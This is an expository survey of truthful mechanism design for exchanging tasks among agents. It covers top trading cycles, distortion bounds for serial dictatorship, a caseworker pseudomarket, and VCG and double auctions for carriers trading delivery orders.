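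A new problem is that some agents may do better by leaving the rest out. Suppose two postmen have letters for the same addresses and would each walk 8, while a third has a letter on a separate road and would walk 6. The shortest route to all the addresses is 14, so together the three save 8, or 2.67 each if they share it equally. The third postman contributes nothing to this saving, so the other two could make a deal without him and gain 4 each.

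Yagodnick and Rosenschein therefore also consider the Shapley value, which gives each agent its average contribution to the saving over all the orders in which the agents could join the group. In this example, the third postman gets nothing and the others get 4 each. When costs are concave, no group can do better by leaving. With only two postmen, the Shapley value gives the same lottery as before, so A can still gain by hiding a letter.

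On maps with loops, no division of the saving may keep all the postmen together. Suppose three roads of length 2 lead from the post office, and roads of length 1 join their far ends. Each of the three roads has an address halfway along and another at the end, and each of three postmen has the two letters for a different road. Alone, each walks 4. One postman can cover two roads in 5 by walking out along one and back along the other, which saves 3. Covering all three roads takes 8, which saves 4. To keep any two postmen from leaving, each pair would have to gain at least 3, so all three together would have to gain at least 4.5, which is more than the total saving.

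## Truthful exchange without money, from one task each to equal caseloads

Zlotkin and Rosenschein's postmen can gain by lying about which letters they have. If each agent instead has exactly one task that everyone can see, it can misreport only how it ranks the tasks, and an exchange rule can make honesty its best choice in every case, even without payments.

Agents who share a depot have no reason to exchange single tasks, because each task is the same distance from all of them. The drivers in the next examples therefore start from different places, and each drives to one task and stops there. Counting the return trip would double every distance but leave the ratios unchanged.

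### Top trading cycles with three drivers

In 1974, Shapley and Scarf studied a market in which each trader owns one house and may exchange it for another. According to *Matching, Allocation, and Exchange of Discrete Resources*, they showed that there is always an allocation that no group of traders can improve on by trading only among themselves. David Gale suggested a procedure, called top trading cycles, that finds such an allocation.

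1. Each driver points to the holder of the task he likes best, which here is the nearest one. He may point to himself.
2. Whenever the pointers form a closed cycle, each driver in it takes the task he is pointing to and leaves the market.
3. The remaining drivers point again, each to the holder of the nearest task that is left. This continues until everyone has gone.

Every round contains a cycle, because there are finitely many drivers and following the pointers from any driver must eventually lead back to one already visited. At least one driver therefore leaves in each round, so n drivers need at most n rounds.

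Suppose driver A is at 0 on a straight road, B is at 10 and C is at 5. A has a task at 17, B has one at −6 and C has one at 5. They have the following distances to drive.

| Driver | A's task, at 17 | B's task, at −6 | C's task, at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17 | 6 | 5 |
| B | 7 | 16 | 5 |
| C | 12 | 11 | 0 |

In the first round, everyone points to C, including C himself, so C keeps his task and leaves. In the second round, A points to B and B points to A, and they swap. The total distance falls from 33 to 13, the lowest possible in this example.

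The procedure also finds exchanges that pairs of drivers would miss. The three dispatch centres on a ring road could save nothing by swapping in pairs, but here they would all trade in the first round, because A points to B, B to C and C to A.

### Why lying does not help

Top trading cycles is individually rational because a driver's own task stays in the market for as long as he does, so he never has to accept a worse one. It is also Pareto efficient. Drivers who leave in the first round get their favourite tasks. Those who leave in the second could do better only by getting a task taken in the first, which would leave the driver who took it worse off. The same argument covers later rounds.

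Roth (1982) proved in *Incentive Compatibility in a Market with Indivisible Goods* that the procedure is also strategyproof. Suppose driver A, reporting honestly, would leave in the third round but wants a task that another driver takes in the first. A lie changes only A's own pointer, and the cycle that removes the task consists of other drivers. That cycle forms whatever A reports, so he cannot get the task by lying.

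A could also try to leave early with a task that is still there in the third round. To get it, he needs a chain of pointers from its holder back to him. Such a chain stays in place until A leaves, because each driver in it is pointing to someone who is still in the market. The task would therefore still be available to A in the third round, when he gets the best of what is left, so he gains nothing by leaving early.

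Roth and Postlewaite showed in *Weak Versus Strong Domination in a Market with Indivisible Goods* that if no trader is indifferent between two items, there is only one allocation that no group can improve on. Ma proved in 1994 that choosing this allocation is the only rule that is individually rational, Pareto efficient and strategyproof, as *Minimalist Market Design* (2024) recounts. A market with one item per trader therefore needs top trading cycles, or a procedure with the same results, to have all three properties.

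### Two drivers who keep their tasks

None of these properties ensures a low total distance. Suppose A stands at 0 and B at −10. A holds a task at −10, where B stands, and B holds one at 11.

| Division | A's distance | B's distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each keeps his task | 10 | 21 | 31 |
| They swap | 11 | 0 | 11 |

A's own task is 1 nearer to him than B's, so he points to himself and keeps it, and B has to drive 21. With a swap, A would drive only 1 more and B would drive 21 less. Without it, the total distance is 2.8 times as long.

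If B's task is at 10 + δ, the ratio is (30 + δ)/(10 + δ), which approaches 3 as δ shrinks. The ratio cannot exceed 3 for any two drivers. Suppose A refuses to swap, and let s be A's distance after a swap and t be B's. A's current distance is at most s, or he would agree to swap. B could reach his current task by driving to A's task (t), then to A's starting point (at most s), and then to his own task (s), so his current distance is at most t + 2s. The current total is therefore at most 3s + t, which is no more than three times s + t, the total after a swap.

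A planner might ignore A's veto and choose the lowest total, but then A has a reason to lie. If the planner relies on drivers to report their locations, A can claim to be at −10, where B is. A planner who treats them equally then has to toss a coin. A's expected distance falls from 11 to 10.5, while the expected total rises from 11 to 21. In *Sublinear Metric Distortion for Matching*, Charikar, Haqi and colleagues (2026) use this kind of impersonation to prove that honesty and short distances also conflict in larger groups.

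### How the loss grows with more drivers

Vetoes can do far more damage when there are more drivers. The next example adapts one by Charikar and colleagues so that each driver starts with his own task.

| Driver's position | His task | Distance | Task in the best division | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | −0.1 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 8 | −0.1 | 8.1 | 8 | 0 |
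| Total | | 15.1 | | 1.1 |

The driver at 1 will accept only his own task, because every other task is farther away. The driver at 2 then keeps the task at 4, because the one at −0.1 is 2.1 away. For the same reason, the driver at 4 keeps the task at 8. The starting division is the only individually rational one, so without money, no rule that respects the drivers' vetoes can improve on it, whether or not the drivers are honest. The other three drivers would save 14.1 in total if the driver at 1 accepted a loss of 0.1.

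The ratio in this example is 13.7, and it approaches 15 as the task at −0.1 moves closer to 0. If the chain continues in the same way to n drivers, the ratio approaches 2^n − 1, or 1,023 for ten drivers.

This is also the highest ratio that top trading cycles can produce. *Truthful Facility Assignment with Resource Augmentation* (Caragiannis, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2016) proves that serial dictatorship, in which agents take turns choosing the nearest free place, has a worst-case ratio of exactly 2^n − 1. Top trading cycles gives each driver the best task left in the round when he leaves. Drivers would make the same choices if they picked one at a time in the order they leave, so the same limit applies.

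Most of the extra distance can fall on one agent. In the table, the driver at 8 travels 8.1, while nobody travels more than 1.1 in the best division. *Fair metric distortion for matching with preferences* (2025) shows that under serial dictatorship the longest distance any one agent travels can also grow in proportion to 2^n.

Choosing in a random order is much safer. Caragiannis and colleagues prove that the expected total is then at most n times the optimum. Let M be the optimal total and d the distance from the driver who picks first to his nearest task. After he takes it, the lowest possible total for the others is at most M + d. If this bound holds for n − 1 drivers, the expected total for n drivers is at most d + (n − 1)(M + d), or nd + (n − 1)M. Since each driver is equally likely to be first, the average of nd is the sum of all the drivers' nearest distances, which is at most M. The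 expected total is therefore at most nM.

With A and B, a random order gives an expected total of 21 instead of 31, because it does not depend on who held which task. But A's expected distance is 10.5, so he would rather keep his task.

Caragiannis and colleagues also examined spare capacity, using agents who choose facilities with limited room, such as doctors' practices or parking areas. If every facility has twice its original capacity, the worst-case ratio for a fixed order falls to log₂(n + 1), about 3.5 for ten agents. With three times the capacity, it is 3. Spare capacity cannot help drivers who exchange tasks, because each task needs exactly one driver.

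### What is known about rules that use only rankings

Top trading cycles and serial dictatorship use only the order in which each agent ranks the tasks, not the distances. Ignoring the distances causes some loss even if everyone is honest. Anari, Charikar and Ramakrishnan (2023), in *Distortion in metric matching with ordinal preferences*, proved that the worst-case ratio of any such rule grows at least as fast as log n. They also designed a deterministic rule whose ratio grows no faster than n², far below 2^n − 1. The table gives the current bounds, with constant factors omitted from those marked "about".

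| Rule | Honest reports are always best | Worst-case ratio for n agents |
|---|---|---|
| Top trading cycles | yes | 2^n − 1 |
| Serial dictatorship, fixed order | yes | 2^n − 1 |
| Serial dictatorship, random order | yes | between about n/√(log n) and n |
| Cluster completion | no guarantee | at most about n^0.79 |
| Any rule that uses only rankings | | at least about log n |

Charikar and colleagues proved the lower bound for random order and designed cluster completion. Under random serial dictatorship, most of the cost arises when the last agents choose, because they have few items left. Cluster completion therefore stops the serial dictatorship before the last few agents choose. It gives each of them an item from a nearby group and, if necessary, moves some earlier agents to items in their own groups. The researchers asked the AI model GPT-6 Astra for ways to complete such an unfinished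 allocation, and it developed this one.

They also proved that every deterministic rule that is strategyproof and Pareto efficient has a worst-case ratio of at least 2^n − 1, so no such rule has a better guarantee than top trading cycles. Randomized strategyproof rules can do better, but their ratio must still grow faster than any power of log n. Charikar and colleagues conjecture that the ratio must grow almost in proportion to n if such a rule is also Pareto efficient.

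### Two or three tasks between two drivers

Once an agent has more than one task, no rule can combine the three properties of top trading cycles. Sonmez (1999), in *Strategy-Proofness and Essentially Single-Valued Cores*, proved this for exchanges of indivisible goods in which at least one agent owns more than one good.

Drivers A and B each have a truck that carries one load at a time and has to return to its own depot after every delivery. For deliveries x, y and z, A's round trips would have lengths 10, 4 and 6, and B's would have lengths 2, 8 and 14. At the start, A has x and y, and B has z.

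| Exchange | A's cost | B's cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 14 | 28 |
| A gives x and receives z | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| A gives x and y and receives z | 6 | 10 | 16 |

Any other division would give one agent a route longer than 14, so an individually rational and Pareto efficient rule must produce one of these two exchanges. In either case, an agent can gain by lying.

If the rule exchanges only x for z, A can claim that z would cost 12. Having y and z would then seem to cost A 16, so the rule has to give x and y to B instead. A's true cost falls from 10 to 6, and the total rises from 12 to 16. If the rule would choose the larger exchange without A's false claim, B can claim that y costs 13. Taking both x and y would then seem to cost B 15, so B gets only x, and its cost is 2 instead of 10.

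With one task each, the drivers cannot disagree in this way about how much to hand over. Sonmez shows that, in a wide class of allocation problems, a rule with all three properties can exist only if each agent is equally well off under all the allocations that no group can improve on. In the example, A prefers one such allocation and B prefers the other.

Researchers have therefore looked at what is possible without one of the properties. *Axioms for Top Trading Cycles in Multi-Object Reallocation* (Coreno and Feng, 2024) describes the results. Under mild further conditions, rules that are strategyproof and Pareto efficient amount to letting agents choose in turn, which largely ignores what they started with. Rules that are strategyproof and individually rational respect these endowments but can be very inefficient.

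Coreno and Feng accept a weaker form of honesty instead. In one of their examples, employees exchange work shifts. With 20 shifts, a worker could receive 15,504 different sets of five, far too many to rank, so each worker ranks only the individual shifts. An extended version of top trading cycles then exchanges shifts one for one, so everyone ends with as many as before. Nobody receives a shift he ranks below the worst one he started with, and no group of workers could gain from a further exchange in which each gives up one shift.

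Under this procedure, a worker cannot gain by lying in one simple way, which is to choose a cut-off in his ranking and move every shift below it that he does not own to the bottom. He may still gain by moving a single shift he does not own to the bottom. Coreno and Feng prove that no rule based on single-item rankings can prevent this while also guaranteeing individual rationality and leaving no useful one-for-one exchanges.

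For the two truck drivers, this procedure exchanges x for z and so reaches the lowest total, 12. A cannot push for the larger exchange because both drivers have to keep the same number of tasks. In other cases, fixing the number of tasks can make the total many times longer.

### Menus and fixed trades

For two agents with additive (also called modular) costs, researchers know exactly which rules are strategyproof, meaning that honesty is each agent's best strategy. Costs are additive when each task adds a fixed cost, as it does for trucks that carry one load at a time. Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues proved in 2017 that, for goods, the strategyproof rules without payments or randomness are the picking-exchange mechanisms. Li, Tao and colleagues extended the result to unwanted tasks in *When is Truthfully Allocating Chores no Harder than Goods?* (2025).

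A picking-exchange mechanism can treat different tasks in two ways:

- For some tasks, it offers one agent a fixed menu of lists. The agent picks the list that costs it least, and the other agent does the rest. For example, A may have to do either task 1 or task 2, leaving the other one to B. A different group of tasks can have a menu for B.
- Each of the other tasks belongs to one of the agents at the start. The mechanism has a fixed set of possible trades, and no task can be part of more than one. A trade takes place if both agents gain and does not take place if either would lose.

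An agent cannot change its menu or the possible trades through its report, so a false report can only lead it to pick a worse list, miss a good trade or make a bad one.

This protection requires the mechanism to ignore many useful exchanges. For the truck drivers, it could offer only one trade, A's x for z. Neither driver could then gain by lying. But if z really cost A 12, A would refuse, and the mechanism could not offer the larger trade instead, although both drivers would benefit.

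Li and colleagues obtain the result for unwanted tasks by taking a strategyproof rule for goods, entering the costs as if they were values, and then giving each agent the other's list. If costs are additive, the two lists always add up to the same total cost for a given agent, so an agent who wants a low-cost list also wants the other agent to have the tasks that would cost it the most.

The same method shows that only with four tasks or fewer can a strategyproof rule always divide them fairly, in the sense that neither agent would prefer the other's list after dropping one task from its own. Li and colleagues also study tasks that two agents can share in any proportion. For these tasks, every strategyproof rule can produce a total cost that exceeds the optimum by any factor, whereas distances on a shared map limited the loss for two drivers to a factor of 3.

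Costs are not additive when a driver visits several places on one trip. In the example with four tasks on a line, the two agents' separate routes add up to 64, but one agent could visit all four places in 44. Swapping the lists therefore no longer turns a rule for goods into a rule for tasks.

Fixed menus and trades can also stop being strategyproof. Suppose A and B share a depot at 0. A holds a task at 11, and B holds one at −5. The rule lets A choose between two more tasks, at 9 and −10, and gives B the other. It also lets them trade the task at 11 for the one at −5.

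If A chooses the task at 9, A's route is 22 long, because 9 is on the way to 11. If A chooses the task at −10 and the trade goes ahead, A visits −5 on the way to −10 and drives 20. But if B reports that it would lose from the trade, A has to visit both 11 and −10 and drives 42. A's best choice from the menu therefore depends on what B reports. With additive costs, A could choose the task with the lower cost whatever B reported.

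The same limitation applies in Coreno and Feng's setting, where workers rank single shifts. A worker cannot report that he wants two shifts together but neither one alone. A driver may have the same kind of preference, wanting a distant visit only if he gets another in the same village.

### Caseworkers with equal loads

Often the workplace itself requires that workers have equal numbers of tasks. In the United States, 368,530 children were in foster care in 2022. Local agencies give each child a caseworker, and many supervisors assign cases in rotation, so the next case goes to whoever has waited longest. Highsmith (2026), in *Improving and Balancing Task Allocation with Market Design*, looks for a better rule that keeps caseloads equal.

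Rotation ignores caseworkers' preferences, which differ by the children's ages, languages and locations. In a survey that Highsmith quotes, one caseworker said that a baby on their caseload had died years earlier, and that the manager still asks before assigning them a case with a baby. In Highsmith's model, cases of various types arrive one at a time, and the agency must assign each one immediately. Every caseworker reports at the start how much each type is worth to her. The value of a caseload is the sum of the values of its cases.

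Highsmith proves that no rule can always be efficient, balanced in the long run and strategyproof. Efficient here means Pareto efficient for the cases that actually arrive. Balanced in the long run means average workloads become equal over time, although they may differ in a given month.

An example shows why. Two caseworkers, A and B, have to share 50 town cases and 50 country cases. A town case is worth 2 to A and 1.5 to B, and a country case is worth 1 to each. If A had many country cases and B had many town cases, both would gain by exchanging five of A's country cases for three of B's town cases. An efficient rule with equal loads must therefore give A all but a few of the town cases and B all but a few of the country cases.

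| B's report about town cases | A receives | B receives | True value for A | True value for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5, the truth | 50 town cases | 50 country cases | 100 | 50 |
| 3, a lie | 50 country cases | 50 town cases | 50 | 75 |

B also prefers town cases, but less strongly than A does. If B claims that they are worth 3, B seems to want them more than A does, and the rule has to give them to B because efficiency requires assigning them to the caseworker who reports the stronger preference. Since caseloads must be equal, the agency can't give B extra cases to offset getting the preferred type, so nothing discourages B from exaggerating.

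A rule can have any two of the three properties. A rule that gives every case to one caseworker is strategyproof and efficient, because every case in the model has a positive value and she would lose by giving any up. Rotation with an adjustment for difficult cases is strategyproof and balanced, but it misses useful exchanges. Highsmith's rule is efficient and balanced in the long run.

### A market with play money

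Highsmith calls this rule the Dynamic Pseudomarket Mechanism. It uses play money that the caseworkers never handle themselves:

1. Each caseworker reports her values for the different types of case.
2. A program gives every caseworker a budget and sets a price for the chance of receiving each type of case.
3. Using the reports, it works out which chances each caseworker would buy. It lowers the budget of anyone who would get too much work and raises the budget of anyone who would get too little.
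4. When the prices and budgets divide up all the expected cases and give everyone the same expected load, the program stops. It then assigns each new case by a lottery with the chances that the caseworkers have bought.

In the example, suppose a town case costs 1.5 and a country case costs 1, so all 100 cases cost 125. If A and B each have 62.5 to spend, A buys about 42 town cases, and B buys all the country cases and the remaining 8 town cases, 58 in total. To equalise the caseloads, the program raises A's budget to 75 and lowers B's to 50. A can then buy exactly the 50 town cases, and B the 50 country cases.

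Highsmith proves that suitable prices and budgets always exist and that the resulting assignment is efficient. The lottery can still temporarily give one caseworker more cases than another. On average, a caseworker's load differs from an equal share by at most the square root of that share. The median caseworker in the United States handles about 14 cases a quarter, so the average difference is at most 3.7 cases. Over a year with 55 cases, it is at most 7.4, a smaller proportion of the total.

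No efficient rule can keep caseloads equal in every outcome. If an agency fills a caseworker's quota with early cases, it cannot give her a later case that suits her better unless it lets her exceed the quota.

### Why lies gain little in large agencies

The pseudomarket is not strategyproof, but Highsmith shows that in large agencies with many types of case a caseworker is unlikely to gain much by lying. As the numbers of caseworkers and types both grow, the probability that any lie would bring her more than a given amount, measured per case she would normally handle, approaches zero.

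This is because an honest caseworker in such an agency already gets almost only the cases she likes best, so even a perfect lie can gain her very little. With hundreds of case types, different caseworkers have different favourites, and an efficient rule can give most of them what they want.

Adding caseworkers would not by itself remove the incentive to lie. If there were only town and country cases, and a thousand caseworkers all preferred town cases, those who ended up with country cases could still gain by exaggerating that preference. One person's lie would hardly affect the prices but could completely change her own caseload.

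Highsmith's result requires that the number of types grow no faster than the number of caseworkers, that no type make up too large a share of the arrivals, and that preferences vary enough. Each case must also count equally towards the workload. If easy cases count for less, a caseworker can lie to get more of them, and in Highsmith's simulations the gains from lying could remain large. Even when these conditions hold, a few caseworkers could profit from lying, because the result is about probabilities.

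### Letting caseloads differ

A rule that gives caseworkers the cases they prefer may still be bad for the children, because caseworkers might prefer cases that require less effort. Highsmith therefore proposes a way to predict whether the pseudomarket would improve or worsen results, using an agency's past records and a short survey of its staff. In simulations with about twenty caseworkers, the predicted direction was correct about 90% of the time.

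According to Highsmith, Baron and colleagues (2024) started from the children's interests and designed a rule for assigning child abuse investigations, which also went to caseworkers in rotation. The rule makes investigators as productive as possible while keeping them at least as well off as under rotation. It is strategyproof but does not require equal caseloads.

| Rule | What it aims for | Equal caseloads | Honest reports are always best |
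|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | equal numbers | yes | yes |
| Highsmith's pseudomarket | cases that suit the caseworkers | on average, over time | no, but lies gain little in large, varied agencies |
| Baron and colleagues' rule | productive investigators | not required | yes |

Baron and colleagues' new rule applies to investigations, which they divide into two types, while Highsmith's applies to the continuing care of children after they leave home and allows any number of types.

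If caseloads don't have to be equal, an agency can compensate a caseworker who takes unpopular cases by giving her fewer cases, which reduces the reason to lie about preferences. It must then explain to the staff why some have more cases than others. Highsmith points out that caseworkers can see how many cases their colleagues have but not what those colleagues prefer. Supervisors also have federal guidance to aim for equitable caseloads, so Highsmith expects agencies to adopt a rule more readily if it keeps caseloads equitable.

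## Carriers that auction delivery orders

Sandholm's dispatch centres had reason to misstate their costs. Haulage firms, or carriers, can avoid this problem by trading delivery orders through an auction whose payments make honest cost reports each carrier's best choice. Such an auction can also assign every order to the carrier that delivers it at the lowest cost, but then an outsider usually has to add money or some carriers have to risk a loss.

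### How an order auction works

Gansterer and Hartl (2021), in *The Prisoners’ Dilemma in collaborative carriers’ request selection*, divide a typical auction into five steps:

1. Each carrier chooses which of its orders to offer to the others.
2. The auctioneer or the carriers combine the offered orders into bundles.
3. Each carrier calculates how a bundle would change its profit and bids accordingly.
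4. The auctioneer allocates the bundles so that the carriers' total profit is as high as possible.
5. The carriers share the gain.

A carrier that wants two deliveries in the same village, but neither one alone, can bid on them as a bundle to avoid winning only one. However, 15 orders can form 32,767 bundles, and a carrier has to plan new routes for each bundle it bids on. *Collaborative vehicle routing* (2017), a survey of the field, therefore considers it impractical to offer every possible bundle. One method it describes lets each carrier offer only a single order. Gansterer and Hartl's auctioneer instead uses a search program to pick compact bundles that lie far apart.

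In the last step, Gansterer and Hartl approximate the Shapley value. They use the bids to estimate each carrier's contribution to the gain, so a carrier may be able to increase its share with a false bid.

### Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism removes this incentive. It chooses the division with the lowest reported total cost and sets payments so that each carrier gains exactly what its participation adds to the total saving.

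Let S be the total saving when everyone takes part, and let S₋ᵢ be the most that the others could save without carrier i. Let bᵢ be the amount by which the exchange lowers carrier i's own route cost, which is negative if the cost rises. Gansterer, Hartl and Vetschera (2018), in *The cost of incentive compatibility in auction-based mechanisms for carrier collaboration*, give the payment for carriers that both hand over and receive orders. In this notation, carrier i pays

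pᵢ = S₋ᵢ − (S − bᵢ).

If the result is negative, the carrier receives money. Its net gain is bᵢ − pᵢ, or S − S₋ᵢ.

In the example with four tasks on a line, B saves 22 by handing the task at 11 to A, whose cost rises by 2, so the total saving is 20. Neither agent can save anything without the other, so S₋ᵢ is 0 for both.

| Agent | Change in route cost | VCG payment | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
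| A | +2 | receives 22 | 20 |
| B | −22 | pays 2 | 20 |

A receives the saving that B reports, and B pays the extra cost that A reports. Each agent's own report can affect only whether the deal takes place. Suppose A's detour costs 2 and B reports a saving of 22. If A claims a cost of 15, it still receives 22. If it claims 25, the deal fails and A loses a gain of 20. Claiming too little is also risky. If B saves only 1, A could secure the deal by claiming a cost of 0, but it would receive 1 for a detour that costs 2.

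B pays 2 and A receives 22, so an outsider must add 20, which equals the total saving from the exchange. If A and B each had to cover half of this deficit, A would end up receiving 12 and B paying 12. This is the halfway price again, which each agent can influence by lying.

A and B can also cheat the outsider together. If B claims a saving of 100 and A claims an extra cost of 0, A receives 100 and B pays nothing. VCG makes honesty the best choice for each agent acting alone, but it does not protect against such agreements.

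Competition reduces the deficit. Suppose only the task at 11 is on offer and a third agent, C, passes it every day on the way to 12. C takes the task at no extra cost and receives 2, because A could have done it for 2. B pays nothing, so the outsider adds only 2. Gansterer and colleagues prove that when costs are additive, the deficit for each traded order is the difference between the lowest and second-lowest costs of delivering it, including the owner's cost. The auctioneer can make a surplus if some orders cost a carrier more together than separately.

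### The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem

The deficit is not specific to the VCG formula. In 1983, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no other payment rule can avoid it in general. Their theorem applies to one owner and one possible buyer of a single indivisible item, under the following conditions:

- Each trader knows only its own valuation of the item and cares only about its expected gain in money.
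- The two valuations are independent, and each comes from a continuous range in which every value is possible.
- The ranges overlap, so a trade is sometimes worthwhile and sometimes not.

Under these conditions, no rule can have all four of these properties:

- The trade takes place whenever it creates a gain, and only then.
- Honest reporting is an equilibrium, so each trader does best by being honest if the other is honest.
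- Each trader expects not to lose, even after learning its own valuation.
- No outsider adds money.

The same theorem applies to a delivery that B might hand over to A. Suppose B's saving v and A's extra cost c are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 30, and each agent knows only its own number.

An efficient rule makes the deal whenever v is greater than c. Let q be the probability of a deal when B reports a particular saving. If B's true saving were one unit higher than that, the same report would earn B q more on average than if it were true. To keep B honest, the rule must therefore let B's expected gain rise with v at a rate equal to the probability of a deal. A's expected gain must fall at the corresponding rate as c rises.

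These rates are the same for every efficient and truthful rule, including VCG, so such rules can differ only by a fixed amount in each agent's expected gain. A fixed charge would drive away a B whose saving is 0 or an A whose cost is 30, because these agents never make a deal and so have no gain to pay it from. Each agent must therefore gain at least as much on average as under VCG, where each gains the entire saving. Since the deal creates that saving only once, an outsider has to supply the same amount again. In the example, the saving averages 5 per day, counting days without a deal, and the deficit also averages 5.

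When carriers' costs are private, the theorem implies that no self-financing exchange can guarantee in general that orders move to the cheaper carrier without giving anyone a reason to lie or stay away. Particular deals are still possible. For example, A and B could agree in advance on a price of 12 for the task at 11, and both would accept it on the day in the example. This price would work every day if B always saved more than 12 and A's cost were always below 12, because then the ranges of A's cost and B's saving would not overlap.

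Carriers can also avoid the conflict by joining before they know their costs. Suppose A and B each pay a fixed membership fee of 2.50 a day for VCG, so that together they cover its average daily deficit of 5. Each expects to gain 5 a day from the payments before the fee, so both benefit from joining. But on a day when B knows it can save only 3, its expected gain is 0.15, which is less than the fee, so B would stay out if it could decide each morning.

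### Truthful rules that pay for themselves

Rules without outside money have to miss some useful trades. With costs and savings between 0 and 30, the loss is moderate.

| Rule | When the deal takes place | Average daily saving | Outside money |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | B's saving exceeds A's cost | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Best truthful rule that balances the budget | B's saving exceeds A's cost by at least 7.50 | 4.22 | none |
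| Fixed price of 15 | B saves more than 15 and A's cost is below 15 | 3.75 | none |

The best budget-balanced rule, which Myerson and Satterthwaite also identified, loses about 16% of the possible saving. The fixed price loses 25%, but it makes honesty each agent's best choice whatever the other reports, whereas the first rule does so only if the other is honest.

The loss can be much smaller in a large market with interchangeable orders. Suppose three owners would save 22, 18 and 9 by handing over an order, and three carriers could each take any one of the orders, at costs of 2, 6 and 8. A double auction, in which both sides submit bids, can leave out the owner who saves 9 and the carrier with a cost of 8, and use their bids to set the prices. The other two owners then pay 9 each, the other two carriers receive 8 each, and the auctioneer keeps 2. None of the traders can change its own price.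 The total saving is 32, compared with 33 if all three orders were exchanged. This is a simple version of an auction that Preston McAfee designed in 1992.

The same method would cancel the only trade in a market with one owner and one carrier. Markets for delivery orders are often this small, because each order has a single owner and a particular address.

Xu, Huang and Cheng (2017), in *Truthful, Budget-Balanced Bundle Double Auctions for Carrier Collaboration*, designed an auction for full truckloads in which each buyer needs one truckload on one route. It is incentive compatible, individually rational and budget balanced, and its efficiency loss shrinks to zero as the market grows. Gansterer and colleagues point out that a carrier cannot both buy and sell in the same round. Many carriers want to do both, because the cost of taking on an order depends on which of their own orders they hand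 over.

In *TRUST-SC*, Bhargavi, Singh and Shukla (2026) use a double auction for a platform that sends people to particular places to take measurements or provide services. The platform groups people and tasks by location, and participants grade one another's trial work. The auction then divides the market at random and uses bids from one part to set prices in the other, so nobody can influence the price they face. Bhargavi and colleagues prove that honest bidding is each participant's best strategy and that nobody loses by taking part.

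However, they build on a method that assumes that demand for one item never falls when another becomes more expensive. Delivery routes often break this assumption. A carrier that wants two orders in a distant village may no longer want one if the other becomes too expensive. An auction that is truthful for separate jobs may therefore not be truthful for routes.

### What honesty costs three carriers

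Gansterer and colleagues keep the efficient division of orders and measure the resulting deficit. They begin with a single order, whose owner reports its delivery cost and which other carriers bid to take over. If the lowest bid is below the owner's cost, the owner pays the lowest bid and the winner receives the second-lowest.

This auction has been described as incentive compatible, but a bidder can sometimes gain by lying. Suppose the owner's cost is 10 and two other carriers have costs of 12 and 20. With honest bids, the owner keeps the order. If the carrier with a cost of 12 bids 9, it wins the order and receives 20, a gain of 8, while the total delivery cost rises by 2. The auctioneer can prevent this by capping the winner's payment at the owner's reported cost. The lying carrier would then receive only 10 for a delivery that costs it 12.

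The paper's general VCG mechanism for bundles doesn't have this flaw, but it can require large subsidies. Suppose two carriers have one order each. Carrier 1's costs are 5 for its own order and 3 for the other, while carrier 2's are 2 for its own and 1 for the other. Swapping orders saves them 2 and 1, respectively. Although both already benefit, VCG also pays 1 to carrier 1 and 2 to carrier 2, because neither could swap without the other.

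Gansterer and colleagues designed the "team bidder" mechanism to reduce such payments. If removing one carrier would leave others with no trades, the mechanism treats them as a team and calculates one joint payment. On the line, A and B form a team, and their payments add up to zero.

The mechanism must still set the price B pays A, which brings back the incentive to lie. Suppose it fixes the price at 12 in advance. On a day when B's saving is 10 and A's cost is 2, the exchange is efficient but B loses 2. B can avoid the loss by claiming a saving of 1, which cancels the deal. If the price instead depends on the reports, both agents can try to influence it. Gansterer and colleagues count this mechanism as incentive compatible because honesty is best for the team as a whole, but it is not necessarily best for each carrier.

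They tested both mechanisms on simulated pickup and delivery orders. Three carriers had depots 200 units apart and up to 15 orders each, of which they offered five. The orders lay within 150, 200 or 300 units of their carrier's depot, so the service areas overlapped to different degrees. "Outside money" in the table is a percentage of the carriers' total profit before the auction. The "someone loses" columns give the share of cases in which at least one carrier was worse off after the three had divided the deficit equally.

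| Overlap of service areas | VCG: outside money | VCG: someone loses | Team bidder: outside money | Team bidder: someone loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.5% | 52.5% | 0.4% | 5% |
| Medium | 4.9% | 42.5% | 2.6% | 35% |
| High | 7.5% | 35% | 2.3% | 35% |

Gansterer and colleagues report 20 cases for each degree of overlap, but 52.5% of 20 is 10.5, so either the count or the percentage must be wrong. The deficit under VCG grew with the overlap because the carriers exchanged more orders.

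Both mechanisms choose the most profitable allocation of the bundles on offer, so these percentages do not measure lost savings. The cost of honesty is a deficit and losses for individual carriers. Gansterer and colleagues consider such losses acceptable if the carriers work together for a long time and each gains on other days, but a carrier that loses regularly would still have reason to leave.

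### Carriers that keep their good orders

Even a truthful bidding rule does not ensure that carriers offer the right orders. Gansterer and Hartl (2021) studied how carriers choose which orders to offer before bidding starts, in an auction without VCG payments. They argue that the auction is so complex that profitable false bids are hard to find, so they gave up the guarantee of honest bidding to ensure that no carrier loses.

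In their auction, the carriers agree to offer orders that are likely to suit the others. To help them choose, a map divided into squares shows how many pickup and delivery points each carrier has in each square, without identifying customers. A selfish carrier ignores the map and offers the orders that earn it the least.

Gansterer and Hartl first construct a prisoners' dilemma between two carriers. Each carrier has one order close to its competitor and one farther from it. Each does better by offering the farther order, whatever the other does, but both would do better if they both offered the closer one. The example assumes that each carrier trades only one order, that all orders bring in the same revenue and that the carriers do not share the gains.

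They then simulated auctions in which each carrier had 15 orders and gains were shared according to contribution. One carrier either kept or broke the agreement, while the others kept it.

| Overlap of service areas | Carrier's gain if it follows the agreement | Carrier's gain if it breaks it | Change in its share of the total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 27 | 26 | −5.22% |
| Medium | 103 | 88 | −3.33% |
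| High | 177 | 181 | −1.12% |

Keeping the good orders usually hurt the carrier because its other orders attracted less interest. When the overlap was high, however, even its least profitable orders were useful to competitors, and keeping the good ones raised its gain slightly. A carrier that cares about profit would then break the agreement, although its average share of the total gain fell.

Gansterer and Hartl conclude that the carriers do not face a prisoners' dilemma and that cooperation is best whatever the others do. Their experiment supports only part of this conclusion, because they left out the case in which every carrier breaks the agreement. Without it, they could not test whether one carrier should cooperate when the others do not.

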